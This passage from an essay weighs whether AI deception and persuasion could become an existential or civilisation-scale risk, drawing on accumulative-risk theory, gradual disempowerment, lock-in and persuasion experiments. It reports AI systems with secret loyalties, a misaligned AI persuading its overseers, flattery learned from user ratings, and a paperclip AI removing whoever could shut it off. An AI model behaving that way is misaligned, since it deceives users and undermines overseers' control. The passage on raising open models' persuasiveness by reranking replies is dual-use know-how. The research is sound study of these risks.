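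Still, fraud is the strongest part of the case for putting present harms first. Its victims are real people with known losses, it is already illegal almost everywhere, and a police force or bank can check whether a new measure reduces it. Little of this is true of political deception. Schroeder and colleagues point out that domestic politicians are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information and may not want to restrict a tool that helps them. For example, the Republican committee that made the Talarico deepfake works to elect senators, who would vote on any federal law against such advertisements.

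Even if this evidence shows that current harms are grave and treatable, it does not show that they should take priority over a less likely but far larger harm. People who worry about the larger harm could agree with every figure above.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

Some who hold this view go further and argue that worrying about civilisation-scale risk makes the present harms worse. In their 2023 statement, Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell called it dangerous for people to distract themselves with imagined AI utopias or apocalypses. These critics say that public concern is limited, and that stories about the end of humanity leave less of it for present harms. Some also suspect that AI companies welcome such stories because they make the products seem powerful and draw attention away from the companies' responsibility for what those products do today.

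Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the first part of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which the journal PNAS published in 2025. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then said how concerned they were about various dangers.

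Headlines about catastrophe raised participants' concern about catastrophe but did not change their concern about immediate harms. If such headlines distracted people from immediate harms, that concern should have fallen. Participants were also much more worried about immediate risks than existential ones to begin with.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that thinking about one danger distracts a person from the other, but much weaker evidence about institutions. A respondent can rate every risk as very serious without giving anything up, but a legislature that spends a month on rules for hypothetical future systems cannot spend that month on voice cloning, and a foundation can give each dollar only once. The experiments did not ask anyone to divide a fixed budget, and the participants were members of the public rather than legislators, editors or funders.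 Reading a few headlines in one sitting also could not reproduce the effect of years of coverage.

A direct test would track committee hearings, research grants and enforcement budgets over time, and estimate where the money and hours would otherwise have gone. That estimate is difficult because alarm about extinction may attract donors and politicians who would never have taken an interest in AI. The two camps also overlap more than the charge implies. Schroeder's co-authors on the swarm paper include Maria Ressa, a journalist who has long campaigned against online disinformation in the Philippines, and Nick Bostrom, whose definition of existential risk did much to start the argument.

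## The view that present harms add up to a civilisation-scale risk

Researchers who study present harms and those who study extinction often see each other as rivals for attention and money. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that it is a mistake to separate the two subjects, because present harms could end in an existential catastrophe if they keep building on one another.

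Most earlier writing described what she calls a decisive risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or permanently cripples civilisation. The usual example is Bostrom's imaginary superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It seizes the world's resources and removes anyone who might switch it off, because both steps lead to more paperclips. In an accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions caused by AI weaken society over time, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions come from many systems that each affect only part of society, rather than one system that affects everything at once, and none of them has to be superintelligent.

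No single scam or deepfake could end civilisation. Anyone who thinks today's AI deception is a civilisation-scale risk therefore has to explain how the harms combine.

### From disturbance to collapse

Kasirzadeh's explanation comes from systems analysis, which researchers have used to study how shocks travel through financial markets and how the climate might pass tipping points. The explanation starts with a disturbance, which may be small. For example, someone might circulate a fake recording of a bank's chairman admitting that the bank is insolvent, leading some customers to withdraw their money. The disturbance then spreads through the bank's links to the rest of society. Other banks have lent to it, firms pay their staff from accounts there, and ministers have publicly called it safe.

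Amplification comes next, as each withdrawal leaves the bank with less cash, which makes the recording look more credible and prompts further withdrawals. Kasirzadeh's own example of such a feedback loop is a government that increases surveillance, meets resistance from citizens, and responds with more surveillance, which eventually weakens democratic institutions.

The bank copes for a while because it has reserves and can borrow. The threshold is the point at which it can no longer cope, and near that point a small shock has a large effect. Kasirzadeh compares this to a glass that shatters under increasing pressure. The trigger is the final shock, which can be small and need not involve AI. A rumour that would have done no harm a year earlier could now ruin the bank, and perhaps the banks that lent to it.

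In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses financial crises as the model case of accumulative risk. During decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. Any bank that ran short could borrow from another, so there were no failures to prompt stricter rules, and nobody noticed or corrected the system's loss of resilience. The example shows that fragility can build up unnoticed, but it is a poor precedent for permanent collapse, since governments rescued the banks and economies eventually recovered.

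### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh describes an imaginary 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER", to show how AI harms might combine. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, AI assistants and connected devices run much of daily life. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-centred blocs.

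By this point in the scenario, manipulation has made rational public debate almost impossible. AI assistants adapt their persuasion to each person's responses, and every success makes that person easier to manipulate. People used to trust private messages because they knew the sender, but convincing imitations of friends and relatives have made those messages unreliable too.

In this scenario, the collapse begins with an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Years of deepfakes and targeted disinformation have left people so divided and distrustful that efforts to restore order fail. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

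In this story, manipulation removes people's ability to cooperate once the power is out, but it doesn't cause the blackouts or the wars. We can't tell from the scenario how much manipulation matters, because a world with mass unemployment and blackouts on three continents would be in serious trouble even if everyone believed the news. The scenario is a thought experiment rather than a forecast, and it requires many steps to all happen. If there were five steps, each with a 50% chance once the previous ones had occurred, the chance of all five happening would be about 3%. That would still be alarmingly high for the end of civilisation, but nobody knows the real figures.

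### Losing the ability to respond

Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) examine how deception could stop a society from dealing with a crisis. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* uses the term "epistemic security" for a society's ability to protect the processes by which it produces, distributes and assesses reliable information. By this standard, a society can be secure even if many of its people hold false beliefs, provided that it can establish what is happening during an emergency and act on it in time.

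According to *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, published by Cambridge's CSER, falsehoods about cures, face coverings and the origin of the virus made a unified public response to Covid-19 harder. Seger and colleagues, who did some of their work at the centre, held workshops on invented crises to find where a response might fail. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026), which also drew on imagined crises, found that realistic fakes and growing distrust of governments and news media were making epistemic security harder to defend. Such exercises are good for finding weak points but cannot show how likely a society is to fail at them.

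Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, connect this weakness to known existential dangers. They focus mainly on the recommendation algorithms that choose what people see on social media, so their argument does not depend on chatbots being persuasive. They think damage to public information matters most where the outcome depends on what large numbers of people do, as with pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. In a pandemic, quarantine and mass vaccination work only if enough people trust the authorities. By contrast, misinformation cannot make an asteroid strike more likely, although it could still hamper the response.

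Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen treat AI deception as a risk factor in Ord's sense. This is easier to defend than the perfect storm scenario, but they do not estimate how much AI adds to any of the dangers they list. They diagram the causal links and tentatively judge that AI's effect on rivalry between states deserves particular attention, because it bears on five of their six sources of risk. They describe such comparisons as speculative.

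Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, sets out the argument in three claims. AI will cause several kinds of harm, the harms together will be much worse than the sum of what each would do alone, and the result could be an existential catastrophe. The claim about interaction does most of the work, and Bales supports it with four ways in which AI's harms could reduce a society's capacity to deal with problems in general:

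- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state.
- Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and public patience, as Covid did in British hospitals.
- Rich people could protect themselves from the harms and so have little reason to use their power to stop them.
- Disinformation could leave people unable to agree on what the problems are.

Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, just as NASA studies how a mission might fail without predicting that it will. Bales deliberately leaves out AI's benefits, such as better detection of disinformation, so the argument cannot show whether AI will make societies more fragile on balance. Bales also agrees with the sceptics that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far.

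### Losing influence without a collapse

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a catastrophe that develops slowly, without a triggering event. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served human interests fairly well because they could not function without people. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep those workers healthy, educated and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from taxes on AI companies' profits, that reason would weaken, even if elections continued. People might eventually lose all meaningful influence over their future without any AI system seizing power.

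Part of the argument concerns manipulation through culture. Harmful ideologies have always needed human followers, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, select and spread ideas could keep such an ideology going after it had stopped serving anyone. They could also test many more versions of a message than people can, and find the ones that best exploit human weaknesses. A system designed only to hold people's attention could have the same effect without anyone intending it.

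Kulveit and colleagues also compare a society's learned defences to antibodies. People slowly learned to recognise spam, and later crude propaganda accounts on social media. AI will produce subtler versions of these problems, perhaps faster than people can learn to deal with them. People also cannot count on using one part of society to correct another. They might ask the state to protect human jobs, for instance, but companies that profit from replacing workers can use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion.

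The end state differs from Kasirzadeh's, because the economy could be growing quickly while people lose control of it. Deception also matters less in this account than the replacement of human labour. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise puts more weight on labour than on deception, adopting Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulation but tracing the path to catastrophe through lost jobs. Someone could accept most of the case for gradual disempowerment and still think deepfakes and propaganda play a small part in it.

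### A model of resilience

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates what all these arguments depend on. Let R be a society's resilience, from 0 (unable to cope with any shock) to 1 (fully able). Each year, AI-enabled harms reduce R by d, while journalists, courts, teachers and regulators restore a fraction r of the missing resilience. The yearly change in R is therefore r × (1 − R) − d, and R settles at 1 − d/r, where repair equals damage.

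If r is always 0.10, yearly damage of 0.02 leaves R at 0.80 and damage of 0.06 leaves it at 0.40. Tripling the damage halves resilience, which is a serious loss, but R does not fall any further. If the damage stopped, R would climb back towards 1.

Now suppose that repair depends on resilience itself, because AI deception also damages the newspapers and courts that do the repairing. Let r be 0.10 × R. Yearly repair is then 0.10 × R × (1 − R), which peaks at 0.025 when R is 0.5. If damage is greater than 0.025 a year, it exceeds repair at every level of resilience, and R falls to zero. The table starts from full resilience.

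| Yearly damage | Resilience if repair stays constant | Resilience if repair weakens with R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Settles at 0.80 | Settles at 0.72 |
| 0.024 | Settles at 0.76 | Settles at 0.60 |
| 0.03 | Settles at 0.70 | Reaches zero in about a century |
| 0.06 | Settles at 0.40 | Reaches zero in about 24 years |

The version with weakening repair can also represent Kasirzadeh's trigger. When damage is 0.02 a year, R rests at 0.72, but a sudden drop of about 0.45 would push it below 0.28, and it would then fall to zero because too little capacity for repair would be left. When damage is 0.024, R rests at 0.60, and a drop of just over 0.20 is enough. Increasing damage by a fifth therefore lowers resilience by only 0.12 but more than halves the shock needed for collapse. Vredenburgh's banks were similar in that they looked sound until shortly before they failed.

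With damage of 0.03, R is at roughly 0.8 after ten years in both versions, although it is heading for 0.70 in one and zero in the other. We therefore could not tell which version was true from evidence that trust or resilience had declined for a decade. The dispute is over whether damage impairs repair. If a voter believes a fake video on Monday and learns the truth on Friday, repair is working. But when a local newspaper closes, or people stop believing its corrections, some of the capacity for repair is lost. The harassment campaigns that Schroeder and colleagues foresee would also reduce this capacity by driving journalists and officials out of public life.

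### Thresholds that nobody has set

Kasirzadeh does not say where the critical thresholds lie, though she suggests that researchers could look for them using historical precedents, expert judgement and continuous monitoring. Without thresholds, almost any bad news can seem to support the theory. A deepfake that spreads unchecked counts as damage, and one that officials catch within minutes can count as a temporary recovery. Her diagram of the process zigzags to allow for such recoveries. Because the theory fits both outcomes, neither gives it much support.

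The number of academics who think in these terms is weak evidence for the view. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 papers and found that large-scale risks from AI tend to be cumulative rather than sudden. But the review recorded what researchers had written without judging whether it was plausible. It is also not independent of Kasirzadeh, who was a co-author.

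Kasirzadeh considers a related complaint, that the accumulative model is too complex to be useful. She replies that the world is complex, and that we can learn what to monitor from a model that reflects this. This is a reasonable defence of studying the problem, but not evidence that a collapse is coming. Vredenburgh makes a more practical suggestion, based on the stress tests that central banks have run since the financial crisis to check whether a bank could survive a specified shock. Governments could run similar tests on public information. For instance, they might measure how long a health ministry takes to get accurate instructions to most households while false ones are circulating. If this took longer every year, it would be a sign of falling resilience, even if nobody knew the exact point of collapse.

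Vredenburgh also explains why waiting for clear evidence could be dangerous. Each new AI product adds very little risk and may bring benefits, so a regulator who assesses one product at a time will nearly always approve it. No single decision seems to go too far, and the danger shows up only when someone considers all the decisions together.

### Whether people would push back

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only the feedback that makes matters worse, and so describe a public that slides towards disaster with little resistance. People have resisted before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Countries also differ in their laws and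 institutions, so they are unlikely to decline together.

If the public fought back, repair in the model would speed up as resilience fell. If r rose steadily from 0.10 at full resilience to 0.20 at none, yearly damage of 0.06 would leave R at 0.58 instead of 0.40, and there would be no collapse. Jedlička somewhat overstates the omission, because Kasirzadeh does allow for recoveries and says that a society's capacity to correct itself shrinks as harms accumulate. But she does not demonstrate this shrinkage, which is the point in dispute. Researchers can use surveys and experiments to investigate whether lost trust recovers.

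AI deception may be harder to resist than the power loom was, because textile workers could see the machines, whereas someone talking to an invented persona does not know there is anything to resist. People may react by distrusting everything they see online, which can do both good and harm. A voter who doubts every video is harder to fool with a fake but also less likely to believe a genuine recording of a politician taking a bribe.

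Jedlička does not find history wholly reassuring either. Resistance can turn violent, and although past societies usually corrected themselves, the next one may not. He warns of survivorship bias, which here means judging the odds only from the cases that survived.

### Collapse, recovery and the decisive moment

Earlier civilisations have collapsed and humanity has survived. Kasirzadeh replies that none of them was as closely interconnected as today's, and points out that Covid spread from one region to disrupt economies and supply chains everywhere. Covid is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly, but vaccines and emergency aid travelled through the same connections, and most of the disruption passed. For a collapse to be permanent, it would have to leave no society with enough working institutions to help rebuild the others. Permanent collapse therefore requires much more than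 a global disaster, and none of these writers shows how AI deception would cause it.

Toby Ord's account of existential risk appears to conflict with the accumulative view. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord writes that an existential catastrophe "must by its very nature be the decisive moment of human history", as opposed to a combination of events that is bad in total. Part of this disagreement is verbal, because Kasirzadeh's definition includes a trigger after which recovery is impossible, and that would be a decisive moment however long the harms had been building. Even gradual disempowerment presumably has a last date on which people could still change course, though possibly nobody would recognise it at the time. Ord's point does count against a looser version of the view, which adds up harms without showing what would make the total permanent.

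Kasirzadeh's main comparison is with climate change, where each emission is trivial but the total could be catastrophic. Ord also treats climate change as a gradual danger, unlike the sudden danger of nuclear war. The comparison shows that many small acts can add up to a global threat even though no single act is to blame, but it does not show that AI deception behaves in the same way. Climate scientists can measure the carbon dioxide in the air and use well-tested physics to calculate its effects, but there is no agreed unit of social resilience and no comparable law that connects deepfakes to its loss. Much of the carbon dioxide released today will also stay in the atmosphere for centuries, whereas people may forget a false story within a week.

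## The view that the main danger is far more persuasive future AI

An AI that people talk to every day could keep influencing them even though they may forget a single false story within a week. Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation group METR, made this point in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), arguing that an AI would not have to change anyone's mind permanently if people trusted its advice above other sources and came back to it before the effect wore off. People who hold this view worry less about today's deepfakes than about lock-in by future systems with this kind of influence over millions of users.

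### Kokotajlo's persuasion tools

The idea is older than ChatGPT. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, wrote *Persuasion Tools* for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how future technology could cause suffering on a vast scale. He listed six kinds of tool:

- Analysers test messages and target them, as political campaigns already do with focus groups.
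- Feeders are the algorithms that choose what people see in news feeds and search results.
- Chatbots talk to the target directly.
- Coaches read a user's past conversations with someone and suggest what to say next.
- Drugs would make people more suggestible.
- The "Imperius Curse", a name borrowed from a spell in Harry Potter, is an input that makes an AI switch sides or adopt a belief. An attacker with a stolen copy of the AI could try inputs on it until one worked, which nobody can do to a person.

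Kokotajlo thought such tools could improve a lot. Many persuasive tactics work only on certain kinds of people and take many attempts to get right. A human persuader can learn from one lifetime of conversations, whereas an AI system could learn from millions. He expected progress to be gradual, defences to improve too, and people's collective reasoning to get somewhat worse, but he did not expect AI to drive the world insane. He worried that this decline would come just as humanity had to deal with advanced AI, and that it could also make wars and revolutions more likely.

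Small improvements can still have large effects. Kokotajlo mentions a tool that makes an ideology's messages spread 10% better. If each reader of an ordinary message passes it on to one new person, it reaches the same number of people in each round. A message that spreads 10% better would reach nearly seven times as many people in the twentieth round. In practice, the message would run out of people who wanted to hear it, which is the sceptics' point about demand.

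Kokotajlo thought persuasion tools probably mattered less than AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, but he put a 5% credence on their mattering more. That figure compares a neglected problem with the one he considered most important, and is not an estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

### Barnes's three levels

Barnes, who drew heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, tried to define how persuasive an AI would have to be to matter. She described three levels, each defined by an effect the AI has on about half of the people who use it.

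| Level | Effect on about half of users | Barnes's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | They talk to an AI avatar, knowing that it may lie and show them fake evidence, and still trust it above other sources for the next few days | 15% |
| Companion bot | After some months they have an emotional bond with a persona made for them, which influences their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
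| Assistant bot | They prefer its advice to their friends' on questions they cannot check, because it has been right on those they can, and they let it filter their news | 30% |

Each figure is the probability that the technology becomes feasible, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI can plan strategically over long periods. It is not the probability that anyone builds such a system or that a catastrophe follows. Barnes called the figures "very made-up numbers".

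Barnes expected persuasion to come early because developers can train for it cheaply. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats, and after each chat the developer could ask whether the person's opinion had changed. Training an AI to explain things correctly would be harder, because the developer would need experts to check the explanations. A company might also build a persuasive AI by accident. If it trains on customer ratings, and customers give higher ratings to answers they already agree with, the AI will learn to tell people what they want to hear. Barnes saw a weakness in this argument, since what people say after ten minutes may not be what they believe or do months later.

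Barnes rated the threat at about a tenth of that from standard alignment failure, in which an AI with the wrong goals takes power. She also suggested that a quarter of such failures might involve society-wide persuasion. The two figures are compatible because the tenth counts persuasion only as a separate problem, while the quarter includes persuasion used in an AI's bid for power. In a note at the top of the essay, she wrote that she had focused too much on whether persuasive AI would arrive first. The bigger risk might be that people learn to make AI follow instructions but still let it distort how they work out what they value.

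### How beliefs could lock in

Ideologies already compete, and those whose followers work hardest to convert others and indoctrinate their children tend to grow. Barnes thinks this growth is limited because people pass on ideas imperfectly, so children drift away from their parents' beliefs, and because an ideology does worse if its claims are plainly false.

Persuasive AI could weaken both limits. An AI tutor could teach the same doctrine to every child and answer each child's doubts individually. More followers would then stay, whether or not the doctrine was true, and the most aggressive ideologies would gain more than they do now.

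People would notice that rival AIs might win over them or their children, which would give them a good reason to avoid outside sources and let an AI they trusted choose what they read. They might welcome this as a defence against misinformation. But a group that shuts out manipulation this way also shuts out good arguments. If several such groups survived, they would be isolated from one another and bad at cooperating. If a government controlled all the AI systems its citizens used, the result could be an authoritarian state that nobody inside it wanted to change.

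Much depends on who has the tools, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that every decade 20% of an ideology's followers leave and 5% of everyone else joins. The ideology settles at 20% of the population, because at that size equal numbers leave and join.

| Who has the tools | Followers who leave per decade | Outsiders who join per decade | Eventual share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
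| Nobody | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| This ideology only | 2% | 5% | 71% |
| Every ideology | 2% | 0.5% | 20% |

If only one ideology had the tools, it could grow from a small minority to a large majority just by keeping its followers, although getting halfway there would take nearly a century. Kokotajlo expected something like this. He thought that access would be unequal and that bigger ideologies would have more money and data to build better tools, so the world would end up with fewer and stronger ideologies. If every ideology had the tools, only a tenth as many people would ever change sides, but this kind of lock-in would be hard to notice because opinion polls would look the same as before.

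More recent accounts don't involve an aggressive ideology. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes "trust lock-in", in which many people come to rely on AI tools that don't deserve their trust, and the tools keep recommending themselves. *A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in*, which its author labels speculative fiction, depicts people whose own AIs help them defend false beliefs indefinitely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) raises the possibility that people's beliefs will depend almost entirely on which AI systems they use most.

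There is also an opposite danger. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), people might become so stubborn in response to AI persuasion that they fail to take important new ideas seriously, at a time when AI is producing many of them. This could happen even if AI persuasion barely worked, as long as people believed it did.

### Persuasion as a route to power

A small group could also steer widely used assistants to take or keep power. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, describes how in *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In her invented example, a company called Apex AI provides the AI advisers for a powerful government council and wants to merge with a rival, Paradox AI. The president proposes to block the merger, but the council's economic models predict collapse. Citizens ask their personal AI advisers,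 most of which run on Apex or Paradox models, and hear persuasive reasons why the merger is good for the country.

This scenario only requires people to accept plausible advice on a complicated question, which is much easier to achieve than getting a committed opponent to give up a deeply held belief. Elections could continue. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagined an America where biased AI systems help the parties choose their candidates and voters pick whoever promises the most generous handouts. A few oligarchs would settle foreign policy and shape public opinion.

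Equal access to AI would not necessarily prevent this. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides of a dispute can use the best models, the companies that supply them can decide which positions the models will argue for. But they also think cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots campaigners compete with richer rivals.

Persuasion might be useful in a coup as well. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), which Hadshar wrote with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, lists it among the skills that would help someone seize a state, alongside weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. One of their main worries is that developers could give AI systems secret loyalties, so that systems in the government or army appear to work normally but serve one person. In a coup, a deception can decide who rules even if it lasts only a few hours. Hadshar told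 80,000 Hours that coups have sometimes succeeded with a single battalion because the rest of the army believed the plotters had already won.

80,000 Hours gives three reasons why a regime that came to power with AI might be very hard to remove. Strikes and uprisings would achieve little if machines did the work and the fighting. A government run by AI could keep pursuing a dictator's aims after the dictator's death. A regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies. This is a stronger argument for permanence than the one about ideologies, but it depends far more on automation than on persuasion. Hadshar accepts that damage to public understanding would probably not concentrate power to this extreme by itself, but *New 80k problem profile* suggests that it may have an "early-ish point of no return", because people who cannot tell what is happening cannot organise against it.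 She found surprisingly little analysis of how this would work in practice. On present evidence, persuasion looks more like a risk factor for this kind of takeover than a sufficient cause.

A misaligned AI might also persuade its overseers. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* argues that the overseers would believe the AI mainly because it had so often been right.

### Reasons for doubt

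Barnes gives several arguments against her own thesis. Our ancestors gained from manipulating others and lost out when others manipulated them, so evolution should have left few easy ways to control a person. The CIA looked for such methods in its MKUltra programme and had little success, although Barnes suspects that the programme was badly run. People have long been able to fake photographs, and this has not caused great harm. People also rarely change their politics, and only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017.

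The evolutionary argument applies best to short encounters with strangers. It is weaker for friends and partners, whom people have good reason to trust, and people might trust an AI companion or long-used assistant in the same way. The argument is also somewhat weaker for short encounters now that AI has out-persuaded professional canvassers and champion debaters in conversation.

MKUltra is also a poor guide to the future, because a modern developer could learn from millions of willing users instead of a few experimental subjects. The low rate of party switching is better evidence, but it only shows how firmly people hold their views against today's campaigns. Someone who feared lock-in could reply that it would not take much more to make views permanent when they already change so rarely.

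Jedlička's objection that societies fight back applies here too. *Slightly super persuasion will do* recounts a conversation with a friend who argued that humans, unlike software, adapt to new forms of attack. It replies that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte all gained enormous power with only human abilities, so a persuader slightly better than the best humans might be enough. But all three had help from war or political upheaval, and far more people with similar ambitions failed. An AI could wait for a crisis and back many candidates at once, as the essay suggests, which makes success more likely but hardly certain.

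Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks technology will defend people against persuasive AI. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), he argued on a podcast that an AI trying to persuade someone will first have to deal with that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart and will block manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, so that no one keeps a decisive lead.

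Barnes partly agrees. She writes that truthful assistants could protect people if they adopt them before powerful persuasion arrives. If they don't, whoever controls the persuasive systems may be able to take over any later attempt to certify honest systems. LeCun's filter also works only if it serves the user, and in Hadshar's example the assistant does the persuading. The disagreement is therefore about who controls the assistants, how many independent suppliers there are and whether users can tell a loyal assistant from a biased one.

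Barnes seems to take most seriously the objection that persuasive AI may matter only briefly. An AI that could plan and act across many fields for months, well enough to do most of a chief executive's job, would have many ways to gain power besides manipulation, and the familiar problem of alignment would matter more. Barnes replies that persuasion needs much less planning, since a conversation lasts minutes or hours, so persuasive AI could arrive several years earlier.

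Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also predicted superhuman persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence, in a post quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). This order appears to have been right so far, at least for persuasion in text. AI agents can carry out long software tasks by themselves, but running a company for months is much harder. The length of the gap is still unknown, and persuasive AI would have far less time to reshape a society in one year than in ten.

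### The three levels in 2026

None of the three levels clearly exists yet, though parts of each do. The highly competent persuader is the hardest to judge. The experiments in which AI outperformed human experts measured how far people's views on particular policies shifted or how much they gave to charity. Barnes's definition instead concerns whom people trust afterwards, when they have been warned that the AI may be lying. Someone could change their mind about a tax after hearing a good argument from an AI and still prefer the BBC to the AI for news.

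The assistant is probably the closest. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. Officials use them too. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that xAI's Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* cites this and a senior American general's account of becoming "really close lately" with a chatbot. But people can use an assistant without deferring to it. A legislator's aide who asks for a summary of a bill may also read the bill. To reach Barnes's level, about half of users would have to prefer the assistant to their friends on questions they couldn't check, and let it decide what news they saw.

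Some people have clearly formed the kind of bond with an AI companion that Barnes described. Commenters on *Slightly super persuasion will do* discuss users who say they are in love with OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude. These users are a poor guide to everyone else, because people who want a companion are more likely to try one and keep using it. The definition also requires more than affection: the companion must be able to change its user's opinions in whatever direction the companion's owner chooses. Simon and Altay question whether human partners change each other's politics, and if partners don't, an AI that was as influential as a partner would not have much influence either.

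Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, is more worried. In *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* (2026), he notes that people who lose touch with reality after long conversations with chatbots were often already vulnerable, such as children or people with mental illness. But he points to exceptions and expects more people to become vulnerable as AI improves, "in the worst case, everyone". *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* also predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than any human within our lifetimes. Altman and Steinhardt attach no probabilities to their predictions, so they are harder to test than Barnes's made-up numbers.

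Barnes also wrote optimistic, central and pessimistic scenarios for five and ten years ahead, and the first five years have now passed. In the pessimistic version, nearly all teenagers have tried an AI companion, 30% of young single people use one regularly, and it is very hard to tell bots from people online. In the central version, assistants give users strong arguments for what they already think and weak versions of the other side's arguments. In the optimistic version, perhaps 5% of the population uses romantic chatbots, and children can't access them.

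In all three of Barnes's scenarios, AI assistants are still obviously limited or clearly worse than human assistants after five years. That forecast was too cautious, given that AI now beats professionals at persuasion and the Pentagon wants it on every network. Barnes's darkest predictions about society, such as isolated ideological camps and state control of people's values, come from the ten-year version of the pessimistic scenario, so they are not due until about 2031.

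## How persuasive AI is and whether there is a ceiling

Barnes thought developers could train AI to persuade people quite cheaply, and the fear of lock-in depends on how far such training could go. Researchers have since run experiments on tens of thousands of people to measure how much one conversation with an AI shifts opinions. Some also help explain why AI persuades so well, which matters for forecasting because if AI's advantage depends on one method, it will stop growing when that method reaches its limits.

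### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The largest of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), tested 19 models with 76,977 British participants. In each conversation, a model argued for one of 707 political positions, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations lasted about nine minutes and raised agreement by an average of 9.4 percentage points compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation.

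A conversation persuaded people more than a written message. Reading a 200-word argument by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, while talking to the same model moved them by about 9. But *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which neither dialogue nor tailored messages beat a single basic argument. The levers study, however, was large enough to detect differences that a smaller experiment could easily miss.

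Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the models and their instructions, to see which changes made AI more persuasive.

| Change | Extra effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power to build the model | 1.6 |
| A newer GPT-4o instead of an older one of the same size | 3.5 |
| Training for persuasion, on freely downloadable models | 2.3 |
| Training for persuasion, on leading commercial models | 0.6 |
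| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.4 |

Making a model larger therefore does little by itself to make it more persuasive. The leading models of early 2025 had a persuasive effect of 10.6 points, and on this trend, doubling that would take several million times as much computing power. The two versions of GPT-4o differed only in the later stages of training, yet the difference in their persuasive effect was bigger than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

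The most effective training method used a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, to choose the chatbot's replies. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the second model selected the one it rated most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. Anyone can download such a model and run it on an ordinary computer, so a propagandist may not need a leading company's product or have to get around its safeguards.

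The more persuasive versions were often less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI with every advantage combined would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

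The falsehoods do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A researcher quoted in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* said that a speaker who needs a million facts will eventually run out of good ones. If so, a persuasive AI can mislead people even if nobody told it to lie.

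### AI against expert persuaders

The levers study did not compare AI with human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited some for four later experiments, which ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

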